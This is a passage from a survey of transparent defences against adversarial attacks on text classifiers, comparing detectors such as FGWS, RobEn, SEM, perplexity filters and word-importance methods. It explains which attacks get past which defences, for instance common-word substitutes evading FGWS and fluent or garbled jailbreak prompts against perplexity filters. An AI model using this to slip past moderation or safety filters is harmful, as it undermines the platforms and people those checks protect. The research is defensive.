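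*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment that revealed the AI's help in stages. People were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, although their confidence had increased. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies that likewise found that adding explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

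The best evidence on the other side comes from experts. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), Siemens factory workers each checked 200 product images for defects. All the workers saw an AI's quality score, and some also saw a heatmap of where the AI had located the problem. Balanced accuracy averaged 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap, which did not slow the workers down. Among 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions in X-rays, balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.8%. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* also reports a positive association between explanations and accurate decisions by lay readers about radiology reports.

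The factory workers could check the AI's claim because the heatmap pointed to one spot and they had a picture of a faultless product to compare it with. An operator who reviews text alarms never has the text from before the attacker changed it. A repair offers only a guess at that text, made by the same system the operator is supposed to be checking. Explanations will probably help most with misspellings and look-alike characters, where the correct form is obvious, and least with plausible synonyms.

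In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students sort simulated security alerts with four styles of explanation. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence display alone, 71% with a written reason, 78% with a statement of what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with the confidence display plus an optional written reason. The gains are large, but each person judged only four alerts per style, the alerts concerned network activity rather than text, and Rajhans works for a security vendor. Some novices also accepted the written reasons uncritically.

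Together, these experiments support the first premise only where the operator can check the evidence independently. Developers of text defences rarely test for this. IT-DT, for example, produces logs for analysts, but Sabir and colleagues did not test whether analysts make better decisions with them.

### Trust and warranted trust

Trust in a system is a willingness to rely on it. That trust is warranted to the extent that people rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes people more likely to follow any recommendation, right or wrong, raises their trust without making it more warranted.

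The table uses results from Senoner and colleagues as a rough check. It shows how often people followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. The last column gives the difference, which would be 100 points for someone who always knew when to follow the AI and zero for someone who couldn't tell.

| Group | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 points |
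| Factory workers, with heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 points |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 points |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 points |

The heatmap made the factory workers much better at telling good advice from bad. The radiologists mostly followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This still improved their accuracy, because the AI was better at the task than they were with the score alone. Such added reliance is riskier against an attacker, who can look for texts that fool both the detector and the person reading its explanation.

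Questionnaires can't separate warranted trust from unwarranted trust. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, found that perceived explainability was associated with understanding, and understanding with trust. But it relied on self-reports and could not establish whether the users' reliance was appropriate. The trust ratings for ExplainableGuard, a defence in which a language model explains its own corrections, have the same limitation.

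High usefulness ratings are also weak evidence that explanations help people. In a small trial of *PiMRef* (2025), a phishing detector, ten volunteers saw emails with the claimed sender and the requested action highlighted, and rated these explanations 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness. A comparison group of ten saw plain emails with no help from the detector, so even a difference in accuracy between the groups would not show whether the explanations added anything to a warning alone.

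### Finding failures before an attacker does

The second premise is mainly about rules. Anyone who reads the FGWS rule, for example, can see without an experiment that an attack using only common words will get through, because FGWS replaces only rare words and the classifier's confidence will therefore not change. But they can't tell from the rule whether FGWS will catch a particular attack that does use rare words, because that depends on the confidence of a classifier they can't read.

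Explanations of single decisions are much less useful here, because they describe past decisions, not what the defence will do next. They can also reassure the people meant to find faults. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations misled data scientists into trusting models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

Automated attacks often find failures faster than any reader, as when Gupta and colleagues found that adversarial training had weakened their model against TextBugger. But a test covers only the attacks that someone thought to include, and a person reading a defence's rules can spot a weakness that no existing attack exploits.

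People also need to interpret the results of automated tests. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) collected 1.5 million successful attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers, then had five people judge each of 5,581 altered texts. Only about half of the sentiment texts had kept their original label, compared with about 81% of the abusive ones. One attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic" and counted as a success because the classifier labelled the new text positive. A developer who sees the changed word will recognise that the classifier was right.

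### Identifying the source of an attack

Different attack programs leave different traces in a text. In *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021) tested how much can be learned from these traces. They ran eleven attacks on three transformer classifiers trained on datasets of abusive comments and sentiment. For each altered text, they recorded the mean and variance of the numbers in every layer of the attacked model. They then trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on these statistics to answer three yes-or-no questions, each of which random guessing would get right half the time.

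| Question about the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Did it use the model's internals? | 74% |
| Did it change whole words or only characters? | 75% |
| Did it try to keep the text coherent? | 78% |

A separate classifier used BERT's representation of each word to look for the altered words. It scored an F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.53 for random guessing.

The answers about the attacker are less informative than they seem. Xie and colleagues list only two attacks, HotFlip and TextBugger, as using the model's internals, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those two programs rather than the attacker's level of access. Accuracy also fell to between 50% and 55% when Xie and colleagues trained the classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. The search for altered words transferred better, with an F1 of 0.69 on unfamiliar datasets.

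Asthana and colleagues later tried to identify the exact program used in an attack, reasoning that many attackers will use convenient public tools. Their best systems detected attacks with 91.7% accuracy and chose the right one of twelve labels (eleven attacks and "clean") 66.7% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, suggest that the risk of being identified might deter attackers. However, identifying a program doesn't identify the person who ran it, and anyone can download the standard ones. A match would help investigators most when combined with other evidence, such as several accounts posting at the same time.

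There is also a mathematical limit on what defenders can infer about an attacker from an observed attack. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, describe an attacker by what it knows about the model, which changes it can make and what it wants to achieve. They prove that for linear models, if any two of these are fixed, some choice of the third makes the observed attack optimal. For example, a message with "fr3e" in place of "free" could come from a spammer who was able to change any word and believed that this one mattered most, or from one who knew the whole filter but had a tool that could alter only this word.

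A defender may not need to identify the real attacker correctly. Choi and colleagues inferred attackers that would have produced the observed attacks, then strengthened their models against those attackers. This gave roughly 90 to 100% of the improvement they would have achieved by knowing the real attacker. Their experiments used linear and polynomial models, which are far simpler than the transformers used for text.

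The third premise only weakly supports transparency, because the systems that identify attacks are hard to interpret. The systems built by Asthana and colleagues combine BERT's representations with dozens of other measurements. Investigators need a good record of each attack, and an opaque defence can store the altered texts and the model's internal numbers as well as a transparent one can. A list of the changed words mainly helps when a person has to compare cases by eye.

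### Reasons for the people affected

If a platform blocks every text its detector flags, it will block some innocent authors' posts or messages because of an unusual word or a typo. The fourth premise is that these authors deserve to know why, whether or not the explanation makes the system more accurate.

European law already imposes a duty of this kind. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers hosting services, including social networks. A service that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover:

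- the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any use of automated tools to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term that the content breaks
- the ways to challenge the decision

The reasons must be clear and as specific as reasonably possible. The duty does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, so much spam is exempt. Article 20 also requires online platforms, except small ones, to have qualified staff supervise complaint handling rather than rely on automation alone.

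The Act does not require a transparent defence. A platform can use an opaque detector to find suspicious posts, have a moderator read them, and cite the insult the moderator found and the rule against harassment. The user then gets a proper reason for the removal, even though nobody can say why the detector flagged the post. Compliance is harder when the platform blocks a post because of the flag alone. The platform must then state the facts behind its decision, and an opaque detector provides little beyond a score. The platform must also name a law or one of its own terms that the post breaks, and using an odd synonym rarely breaks either.

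Explanations can also make removals more acceptable. The review *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* describes a content moderation study in which people found explained removals by humans and AI together more trustworthy and acceptable than the same removals by humans alone. But acceptance doesn't show that an explanation is true, because people could accept a plausible false one just as readily. A false explanation would lead a user to appeal on the wrong grounds.

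Giving reasons might also help attackers improve their next attempt, but this objection applies to every form of transparency. The fourth premise supports explaining each decision, because a user who knows only the general rule can't tell how the platform applied it to a particular post. A readable rule is still useful during an appeal, when the user and the moderator can check whether the stated reason follows from the rule.

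## Defences that follow readable rules

Some defences are short enough to print on one page, so a user or a moderator could follow most of the steps by hand. Many of them discard information before the text reaches the classifier. They replace rare words with common ones, misspellings with dictionary words, and groups of synonyms with a single word, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to change what the classifier receives. These rules also remove some of the vocabulary from ordinary users' text, and how much this reduces accuracy depends on the rule and the task.

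### Replacing rare words

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) found in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* that attacks that swap synonyms tend to replace words with rarer ones. When PWWS attacked IMDB reviews, the words it removed typically occurred about 1,000 times in the training data, while their replacements typically occurred about 150 times, even excluding those that never occurred there. The gap was even wider for synonyms chosen at random, so it probably comes from the thesaurus rather than the attack's search, because most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself.

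FGWS turns this observation into a detector. Let φ(w) be the natural logarithm of the number of times a word w occurs in the training data. Given a text X that the classifier labels y, FGWS takes four steps:

1. Mark every word with φ(w) < δ as rare.
2. For each rare word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings, and pick the most frequent of these.
3. Swap that candidate in if it is more frequent than the rare word. The result is a new text X′.
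4. Flag X as adversarial if P(y|X) − P(y|X′) > γ.

Mozes and colleagues chose δ by trying several values on attacked validation texts and set γ so that the rule flagged no more than 10% of clean ones.

In an invented example, "first-class" has replaced "excellent" in the restaurant review, δ is 3.9 and γ is 0.05. This δ makes any word with fewer than 50 occurrences rare. "First-class" occurs 12 times (φ = 2.5), so it counts as rare. Its candidate replacements are "excellent" with 2,000 occurrences (7.6), "superb" with 600 (6.4) and "top-notch" with 40 (3.7), and FGWS chooses "excellent" because it is the most frequent. The classifier gave the attacked review an 80% probability of being negative and gives the new version 4%. The drop of 0.76 exceeds γ, so FGWS raises an alarm.

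Clean reviews contain rare words too, so FGWS can mistake them for attacks. In "The turbot is excellent", it might replace "turbot" with "fish". The probability of "positive" moves from 98% to 97%, and FGWS does not flag the review. In "The service was glacial", it might replace "glacial" with "cold". If the probability of "negative" then falls from 90% to 78%, FGWS wrongly flags the review.

In the restaurant review, a common substitute such as "fine" would have escaped, because FGWS would have had no rare word to replace.

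The table shows how FGWS performed with RoBERTa as the target model. The genetic attack produces altered texts over many generations and keeps those that most reduce the classifier's confidence. DISP is the pair of trained networks that finds and replaces altered words.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy under attack, undefended | After DISP's repairs | After FGWS's repairs | FGWS recall | FGWS false alarm rate |
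|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS | 41.0% | 68.7% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 9.3% |
| IMDB, genetic | 47.7% | 74.1% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 9.3% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 65.6% | 11.4% |
| SST-2, genetic | 40.8% | 60.1% | 61.7% | 57.0% | 11.4% |

FGWS, which uses word counts and a thesaurus, therefore repaired these texts better than DISP, which uses two neural networks. In one case, PWWS had changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in a text praising a romantic comedy. FGWS restored both original words, while DISP changed "impertinent" to "little" and left "odoriferous" unchanged.

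Replacing the rare words in every text, flagged or not, lowered RoBERTa's clean accuracy by only 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 points on SST-2. False alarms are a bigger problem. At the detection and false alarm rates for PWWS attacks on IMDB, a million texts containing 1,000 attacks would set off about 93,700 alarms, of which 764 would be real. A stricter threshold γ reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. With false alarm rates of 1% and 5%, FGWS caught between 34% and 90% of the attacks on IMDB, depending on the attack and the threshold.

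### Word frequency in recent comparisons

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative recent test because its detector differs from FGWS mainly in how it finds suspicious words. It uses a network trained to spot words that another network has swapped into a sentence. It hides the five most suspicious words and, like FGWS, flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes too much. The table gives recall at a 10% false alarm rate with BERT as the target model. TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on grammar and fluency. The perplexity detector flags texts to which the language model GPT-2 assigns low probability.

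| Dataset | Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Perplexity | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% |
| AG News | FGWS | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| AG News | RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |
| IMDB | Perplexity | 43.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| IMDB | FGWS | 84.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| IMDB | RTD-Guard | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |

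FGWS does best against PWWS, probably because both take synonyms from WordNet and FGWS can often find the word that the attack removed. It does much worse against BAE, which picks words that a language model rates as likely in that position, and such words are often common. Mozes and colleagues had left open whether FGWS would catch attacks without a clear frequency gap between the original words and their substitutes. In a preliminary test, they forced attacks to use substitutes as frequent as the originals, and the attacks became much weaker because they had fewer words to choose from. BAE's results suggest that an attacker can narrow the gap without that restriction.

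Zhu and colleagues developed RTD-Guard themselves. FGWS also scores lower than the proposed detector in another paper, *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025). On AG News with BERT, FGWS classified 89% of clean and PWWS texts correctly. The new detector scored 96%, as did WDR, which is trained on how the classifier reacts when each word is deleted.

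Rusert (2025), who was not proposing a new detector, found FGWS more competitive in *RedHerring Attack*. It was the most accurate of three detectors in nine of fourteen combinations of dataset and classifier, and its accuracy was between 81% and 92% in all but one. However, these tests all used the PWWS attack, which suits FGWS. Rusert also showed that an attacker can make FGWS raise false alarms on texts that the classifier labels correctly.

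FGWS struggles to find synonyms for words with altered letters, so *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* gives no FGWS results for the TextBugger or DeepWordBug attacks.

### Correcting the spelling first

The obvious defence against misspellings is to put a spelling corrector in front of the classifier. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) built a partly readable one in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. It records each word's first letter, last letter and an unordered count of the letters between. A recurrent network, which processes the words in sequence, then predicts each intended word from a list of 10,000. Pruthi and colleagues trained this network on film reviews with artificial misspellings, and what it learned is not readable.

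The input format follows a rule that anyone can check. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same first letter, last letter and inner letters, so the network receives the same input for both. Swapping two inner letters should therefore have no effect, and in one version of the defence, BERT's accuracy was 88.3% both with and without such swaps.

When the network outputs "unknown", the corrector can fall back on a readable rule, either leaving the word as it is or replacing it with the neutral word "a". It can also pass the word to a second network with a larger vocabulary, but this adds another unreadable part. The table compares these fallbacks on short film reviews, with BERT as the target model and an attacker that could insert, drop, swap or replace inner letters.

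| Fallback | Words misread | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Leave the word | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Ask a larger network | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace it with "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The crudest fallback, which replaces any word the network doesn't recognise with "a", misreads the most words but protects the classifier best. An attacker who tries twenty misspellings of such a word gets "a" every time, whereas the larger network may return several different words, one of which may fool the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues define sensitivity as the number of distinct outputs divided by the number of misspellings tried. For models such as BERT, sensitivity was 11% with "a", 15% with the larger network and 30% when the corrector left the word unchanged.

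These attacks changed only one or two letters in a review. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) retested the corrector against an attacker who could misspell every word. BERT with the corrector averaged 35.3% accuracy over six language tasks. Zhu and colleagues left misspellings out of their comparison partly on the grounds that spell-checkers often filter them easily. That looks too optimistic when an attacker can misspell every word.

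### One code for a word and its typos

RobEn, the method of Jones and colleagues, replaces the trained corrector with a fixed table. The table assigns each of 100,000 common words to a cluster, and the classifier receives only the cluster's most frequent word. If a word and every typo the attacker is allowed to make lead to the same cluster, none of those typos changes the classifier's input.

The permitted typos are one edit per word, with the first and last letters fixed. Even so, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions. RobEn makes exhaustive checking feasible because nearly all sentences have only a few possible encodings. For 66% of the sentences in SST-2 there is just one, so a single run of the classifier covers every permitted typo. For the others, Jones and colleagues run the classifier on each possible encoding. This provides a guarantee that covers every permitted typo,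 so RobEn is a certified defence with a readable rule, although the classifier applied to the encodings is still BERT.

Clustering is difficult because different words share typos. "Aut" could be "at" with a letter added or "aunt" with one missing. If "at" and "aunt" are in different clusters, one of them has a typo that changes its code. Merging the clusters fixes this, but "abet" also shares a typo with "at" ("aet"), and a chain of such links soon joins words that share no typo, such as "at" and "about". If every word ends up in the same cluster, typos can't fool the classifier, but it can't tell any two words apart. Giving each word its own cluster keeps all the information but lets many typos change the code.

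Jones and colleagues call resistance to typos stability and the preservation of differences between words fidelity. They score a clustering as

λ · Fid + (1 − λ) · Stab

Stab = − Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

Fid = − Σ ρ(w) · ‖v_w − μ_w‖²

Here ρ(w) is the word's relative frequency, and B(w) is the set of codes that its typos can receive. The vector v_w has a 1 in the position for w and zeros elsewhere, and μ_w is the average of these vectors over the word's cluster, weighted by frequency. The method starts with one word per cluster and repeatedly makes the merger that raises the score most, until none raises it. Typos outside the 100,000 words get the code of the most frequent word they could have come from.

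The fidelity formula penalises merging a rare word with a common one only slightly. For a cluster of two words, the loss per occurrence is 2p(1 − p), where p is the more common word's share of the occurrences. The loss is 0.5 when the words are equally common and about 0.02 when one is 99 times as common as the other. The classifier learns to treat the shared code as the common word, so it gives the rare word the common word's meaning.

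The averages over the six tasks show how well the table protects against typos and how much accuracy is lost by using it. The first two attacked scores come from a limited search for harmful typos, so the true worst-case scores may be lower. The RobEn scores cover every permitted typo.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with the spelling corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% |
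| RobEn, stability only | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| RobEn, balanced (λ = 0.3) | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The balanced version protects better than the version built only for stability, because a classifier that mislabels the clean text is also wrong under attack. The guarantee covers only the permitted edits, which exclude changing a word's first letter, making two edits in one word, splitting a word with a space and replacing words with synonyms.

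### One code for a group of synonyms

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to synonyms. Its Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) goes through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the least. For each word without a code, SEM finds the ten nearest neighbours within a fixed distance, using embeddings tuned to synonyms. If any of these neighbours already have codes, SEM gives the word the code of the closest one that does. Otherwise, it uses the word itself as the code. It then assigns the same code to any neighbours that still lack one.

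If "excellent" comes first, "first-class" might receive the code "excellent". The swap in the restaurant review then has no effect, because the classifier receives the same sentence with or without it. The classifier has also been trained on encoded text. The table shows BERT's results.

| Dataset | Clean, undefended | Clean, SEM | Under PWWS, undefended | Under PWWS, SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.3% | 89.5% | 40.7% | 89.3% |
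| AG News | 94.6% | 94.1% | 68.0% | 88.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers (ten topics) | 77.7% | 76.2% | 34.3% | 66.8% |

SEM also kept more accuracy on clean text than interval bounds did. On IMDB, with a simpler network than BERT, SEM scored 86.8% on clean text and 71.1% under the PWWS attack, while interval bounds scored 78.6% and 72.5%.

These results are strong, but they come from samples of 200 texts per model and dataset. Wang and colleagues also built the synonym sets for all their methods from the same embeddings. If the attacks used those sets too, the test favours SEM, since most of the attacker's swaps would fall inside SEM's clusters. An attacker with a different thesaurus could choose a synonym from another cluster and change the code.

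Such gaps are unavoidable because synonyms do not fall into separate groups. SEM gives a word the code of a neighbour, which may itself have been given the code of another neighbour. The code for "good" could therefore spread to "decent" and then to "passable", although few readers would treat "good" and "passable" as synonyms. If SEM starts from both ends of such a chain, two close synonyms in the middle can end up with different codes. Going through the dictionary in order of word frequency reduced this problem in the experiments but could not remove it.

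The recent comparisons by Zhu and colleagues and by Rusert cover only detectors. RobEn, SEM and the spelling corrector change the input without flagging anything, so the newer results for FGWS are of little use for judging how these methods would rank today.

### Flagging improbable text

Attacks on chatbots sometimes add a string of garbled characters that an optimiser has found to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. For a prompt of n tokens, the logarithm of its perplexity is

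log PPL = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

and the filter flags the prompt if this exceeds a threshold T. A short garbled string can hide in a long prompt, so Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, also tested a version that scores ten tokens at a time. Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens that average 3 on this scale and ten garbled ones that average 9, and let T be 5. The whole prompt averages 3.6 and passes. The last ten tokens score 9, and the windowed filter flags them.

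An operator can read the threshold and see from the token scores which part of the prompt triggered the alarm. But the scores come from a neural network, so nobody can tell why it assigns one phrase a lower probability than another.

Jain and colleagues set T at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter caught at least 99% of the garbled prompts across five chatbots. But the windowed version also flagged an average of 9% of ordinary instructions, ranging from 2% to 16% depending on which language model did the scoring. Jain and colleagues conclude that discarding one in ten harmless prompts would be untenable, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) adds that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold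 may not suit every subject.

The filter depends on the attack being garbled. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found that a perplexity filter raised no alarms in 3,000 test records of fluently worded attacks. Synonym swaps fall between garbled and fluent attacks because they leave most of the sentence intact. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, a perplexity check caught at best 70% of them, and only 14% of those made by TF-adj on Yelp reviews.

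### What a rule throws away

If an encoding maps two texts to the same code, a classifier that receives only the code must give them the same label. When their correct labels differ, it gets at least one of them wrong. The loss of accuracy on clean text therefore depends on how often the rule erases a difference that determines the correct label.

RobEn lowered clean accuracy by 6.3 points on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, by 10.7 on film reviews and by 15.5 on MNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. A film review often repeats its opinion in several words, whereas a single word can determine whether one sentence follows from another.

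Wang and colleagues anticipated the objection that SEM erases fine distinctions. They replaced 10% of the words in AG News texts with random dictionary words, and a classifier's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. But AG News is an easy case, because a report on a football match contains many words that identify it as sport. They also chose the words at random, while SEM merges "good" with "decent" wherever they occur. A classifier that has to tell four-star reviews from five-star ones would probably lose more accuracy.

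Names are at risk because many are rare and have no synonyms. On a task that asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, the spelling corrector with the "a" fallback lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 89% to 84%. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this drop to the corrector changing correctly spelled names. Two sentences about different companies can become identical once both names are replaced with "a". Leaving unknown words unchanged avoided the entire loss but gave attackers more options.

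The same problem probably affects dialect, although these experiments report accuracy by dataset, not by group of writers. A word that is rare in the training data may be common where the writer lives. The Scots word "dinna" means "do not", and it differs from "Donna" by one inner letter. If "dinna" is missing from RobEn's vocabulary, the table could encode "I dinna like it" as "I Donna like it", which removes the negation. A drop of one or two points in average accuracy can hide a much larger drop for people who write in dialect.

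A readable table lets the operator look for such cases before anyone complains. They can print the clusters, run a list of local words and names through them, and give "dinna" its own code. Each addition weakens the defence, though, because a misspelling of "Donna" can then turn into "dinna", and the attacker has one more code to aim for.

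## Detecting attacks from word importance

Some detectors measure how much each word contributes to the classifier's answer, which word counts and spelling tables do not measure. An attacker usually changes as few words as possible, so the wrong label has to depend heavily on those few. In ordinary texts, the support for the label tends to come from several places.

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, describe a film review containing the phrases "worst trash" and "sick joke". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", which flipped the classifier's label from negative to positive. The table shows how the classifier's scores change when one word at a time is left out of the original review and the altered one. The scores are logits, which a classifier converts into probabilities. Each number is the score for the label that the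 classifier gave the complete version, minus the score for the other label. A negative number means that the label has flipped.

| Missing word | Original review (negative) | Altered review (positive) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Without "worst", the original review is still clearly negative, because the rest of it is scathing. The altered review loses its positive label if either "tough" or "silly" is removed. It also nearly loses that label without "absolutely", a word the attacker never touched, so a large effect from removing a word doesn't prove that the attacker changed it.

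The contrast should be weaker in short texts. "The Fish N Chips are excellent" contains a single opinion, so removing "excellent" from the clean review may change its label as easily as removing "first-class" from the attacked one. Zhu and colleagues, who developed the detector RTD-Guard, also point out that the attacker ranks words by their effect on the correct label, while the defender has only the wrong label, so the two rankings may differ.

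### Four ways to measure importance

The simplest measure of a word's importance, and one that many attacks use, is how much the classifier's output changes when the word is removed. When two words convey the same thing, this measure underrates both, because removing only one has little effect on the output.

Shapley values deal with this by averaging a word's effect over different contexts. They come from game theory, where they divide a reward fairly among players who contributed different amounts. Let M be the set of n words in a text and f(S) the classifier's output when only the words in S are present. The Shapley value of word i is

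φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ M∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

For two words, this is the average of two differences. In the invented review "Excellent, superb", for example, f is the probability that the review is positive.

| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| "Excellent" | 90% |
| "Superb" | 80% |
| Both | 95% |

"Excellent" adds 40 points when it comes first (90 − 50) and 15 when it comes second (95 − 80), so its Shapley value is the average, 27.5 points. "Superb" adds 30 points when it comes first and 5 when it comes second, for a value of 17.5. The two values sum to 45 points, the difference between the scores of the full review and an empty one. Deleting one word at a time would have given the words only 15 and 5 points.

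The exact calculation uses every subset of the words, and a text of 20 words has more than a million subsets. Detectors therefore use approximations such as DeepSHAP, which was designed for neural networks.

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when a word's embedding changes slightly. Gradients are quick to compute, but the defender needs access to the model's internals. They can also be misleading, because replacing a word moves its embedding a long way, and the output may not keep changing at the same rate. A variant called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank embedding to the real one.

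Attention weights are the fourth option for measuring word importance. Attention rollout multiplies the weights from successive layers to estimate how much each word contributes to the final representation. This describes how information moves through the network, not how much each word affects the predicted label.

A person can read any of these scores next to the words they belong to. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* shows that attackers can distort the scores too, so they are not always trustworthy. Detecting an attack also requires a way to decide which patterns of scores count as one.

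### A signature of Shapley values

Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, adapted a detector from image recognition. They built it in four steps:

1. Train a classifier, in this case a recurrent network, on texts cut or padded to 100 words.
2. Attack it with PWWS and collect equal numbers of original and altered texts.
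3. Estimate every word's Shapley value for every class with DeepSHAP. With two classes, each text gets a "signature" of 200 numbers.
4. Train a second model to tell the signatures of altered texts from those of ordinary ones.

They tried three models for the last step. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, and a support vector machine (SVM) draws a straight or curved boundary between two groups of points. The table gives F1 scores.

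| Last step | AG News | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| SVM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

For comparison, FGWS scored 0.77 on IMDB and 0.63 on SST-2 against the same attack on a similar classifier. The lower scores on SST-2, where the typical text has 16 words, fit the expectation that attacks are harder to detect in short texts.

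When Huber and colleagues plotted the AG News signatures in two dimensions, the ordinary texts formed four clusters, one for each topic, and most of the altered texts fell into a single cluster of their own. That would explain why fairly simple models could tell altered texts from ordinary ones.

The detectors did much worse on unfamiliar data. One trained on Yelp scored 0.71 on IMDB and 0.66 on SST-2. Training on IMDB and testing on SST-2 gave 0.56, and the reverse gave 0.42, although both datasets consist of film reviews. Under the usual formula, flagging every text in a balanced test set scores 0.67, so most of these results are no better than that. One possible reason for the drop is that a signature lists words by position, and a short extract padded to 100 words has a very different layout from a long review.

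An operator can read the Shapley values, and a chart of them would show "first-class" pushing the restaurant review towards "negative". But the operator can't read the rule that any of the three models above uses to turn 200 values into a verdict. Huber and colleagues also tried a linear SVM, whose rule is the closest to readable because it has one weight per value. It scored 0.67 on AG News, compared with about 0.90 for the others. But this is a poor test of readable rules in general, because each weight belongs to a position in the text, and an attacker can change a word anywhere.

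### The reaction to each missing word

Word-level differential reaction (WDR), the measure that Mosca and colleagues proposed, does not depend on position. Let y* be the label of the full text, and let f(x∖x_i)_y be the logit of class y after a marker for an unknown word has replaced word i. Then

WDR(x_i) = f(x∖x_i)_{y*} − max over y ≠ y* of f(x∖x_i)_y

The detector sorts the leads in the table at the start of this section by size, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length, and passes it to a boosted-tree model. Mosca and colleagues trained this model on 1,500 ordinary IMDB reviews and 1,500 altered by PWWS attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They compared six kinds of model for this last stage, and the F1 scores ranged only from 90.4% to 92.4%.

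The next table shows how the trained detector performed in other settings without retraining. Rotten Tomatoes is a dataset of short film reviews.

| Dataset and attack | WDR, F1 | FGWS, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS (as in training) | 92.1% | 89.5% |
| AG News, PWWS | 93.1% | 89.5% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 94.2% | 86.0% |
| IMDB, BAE | 88.0% | 65.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 74.1% | 78.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | 68.5% | 29.4% |

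WDR transfers far better than the Shapley signatures did, and it handles BAE, which defeats FGWS by substituting common words. It is again weakest on short texts. Mosca and colleagues give the reason suggested above, that a short review may have few words that matter, so its own key words resemble an attacker's replacements.

Operators can lower the detector's threshold to miss fewer attacks. On IMDB, this raised recall from 95.2% to 98.4%, and Mosca and colleagues describe the drop in precision and F1 as small. But the false alarm rate rose from 10.5% to 17.7%, which would matter a great deal in a service where almost all texts are clean.

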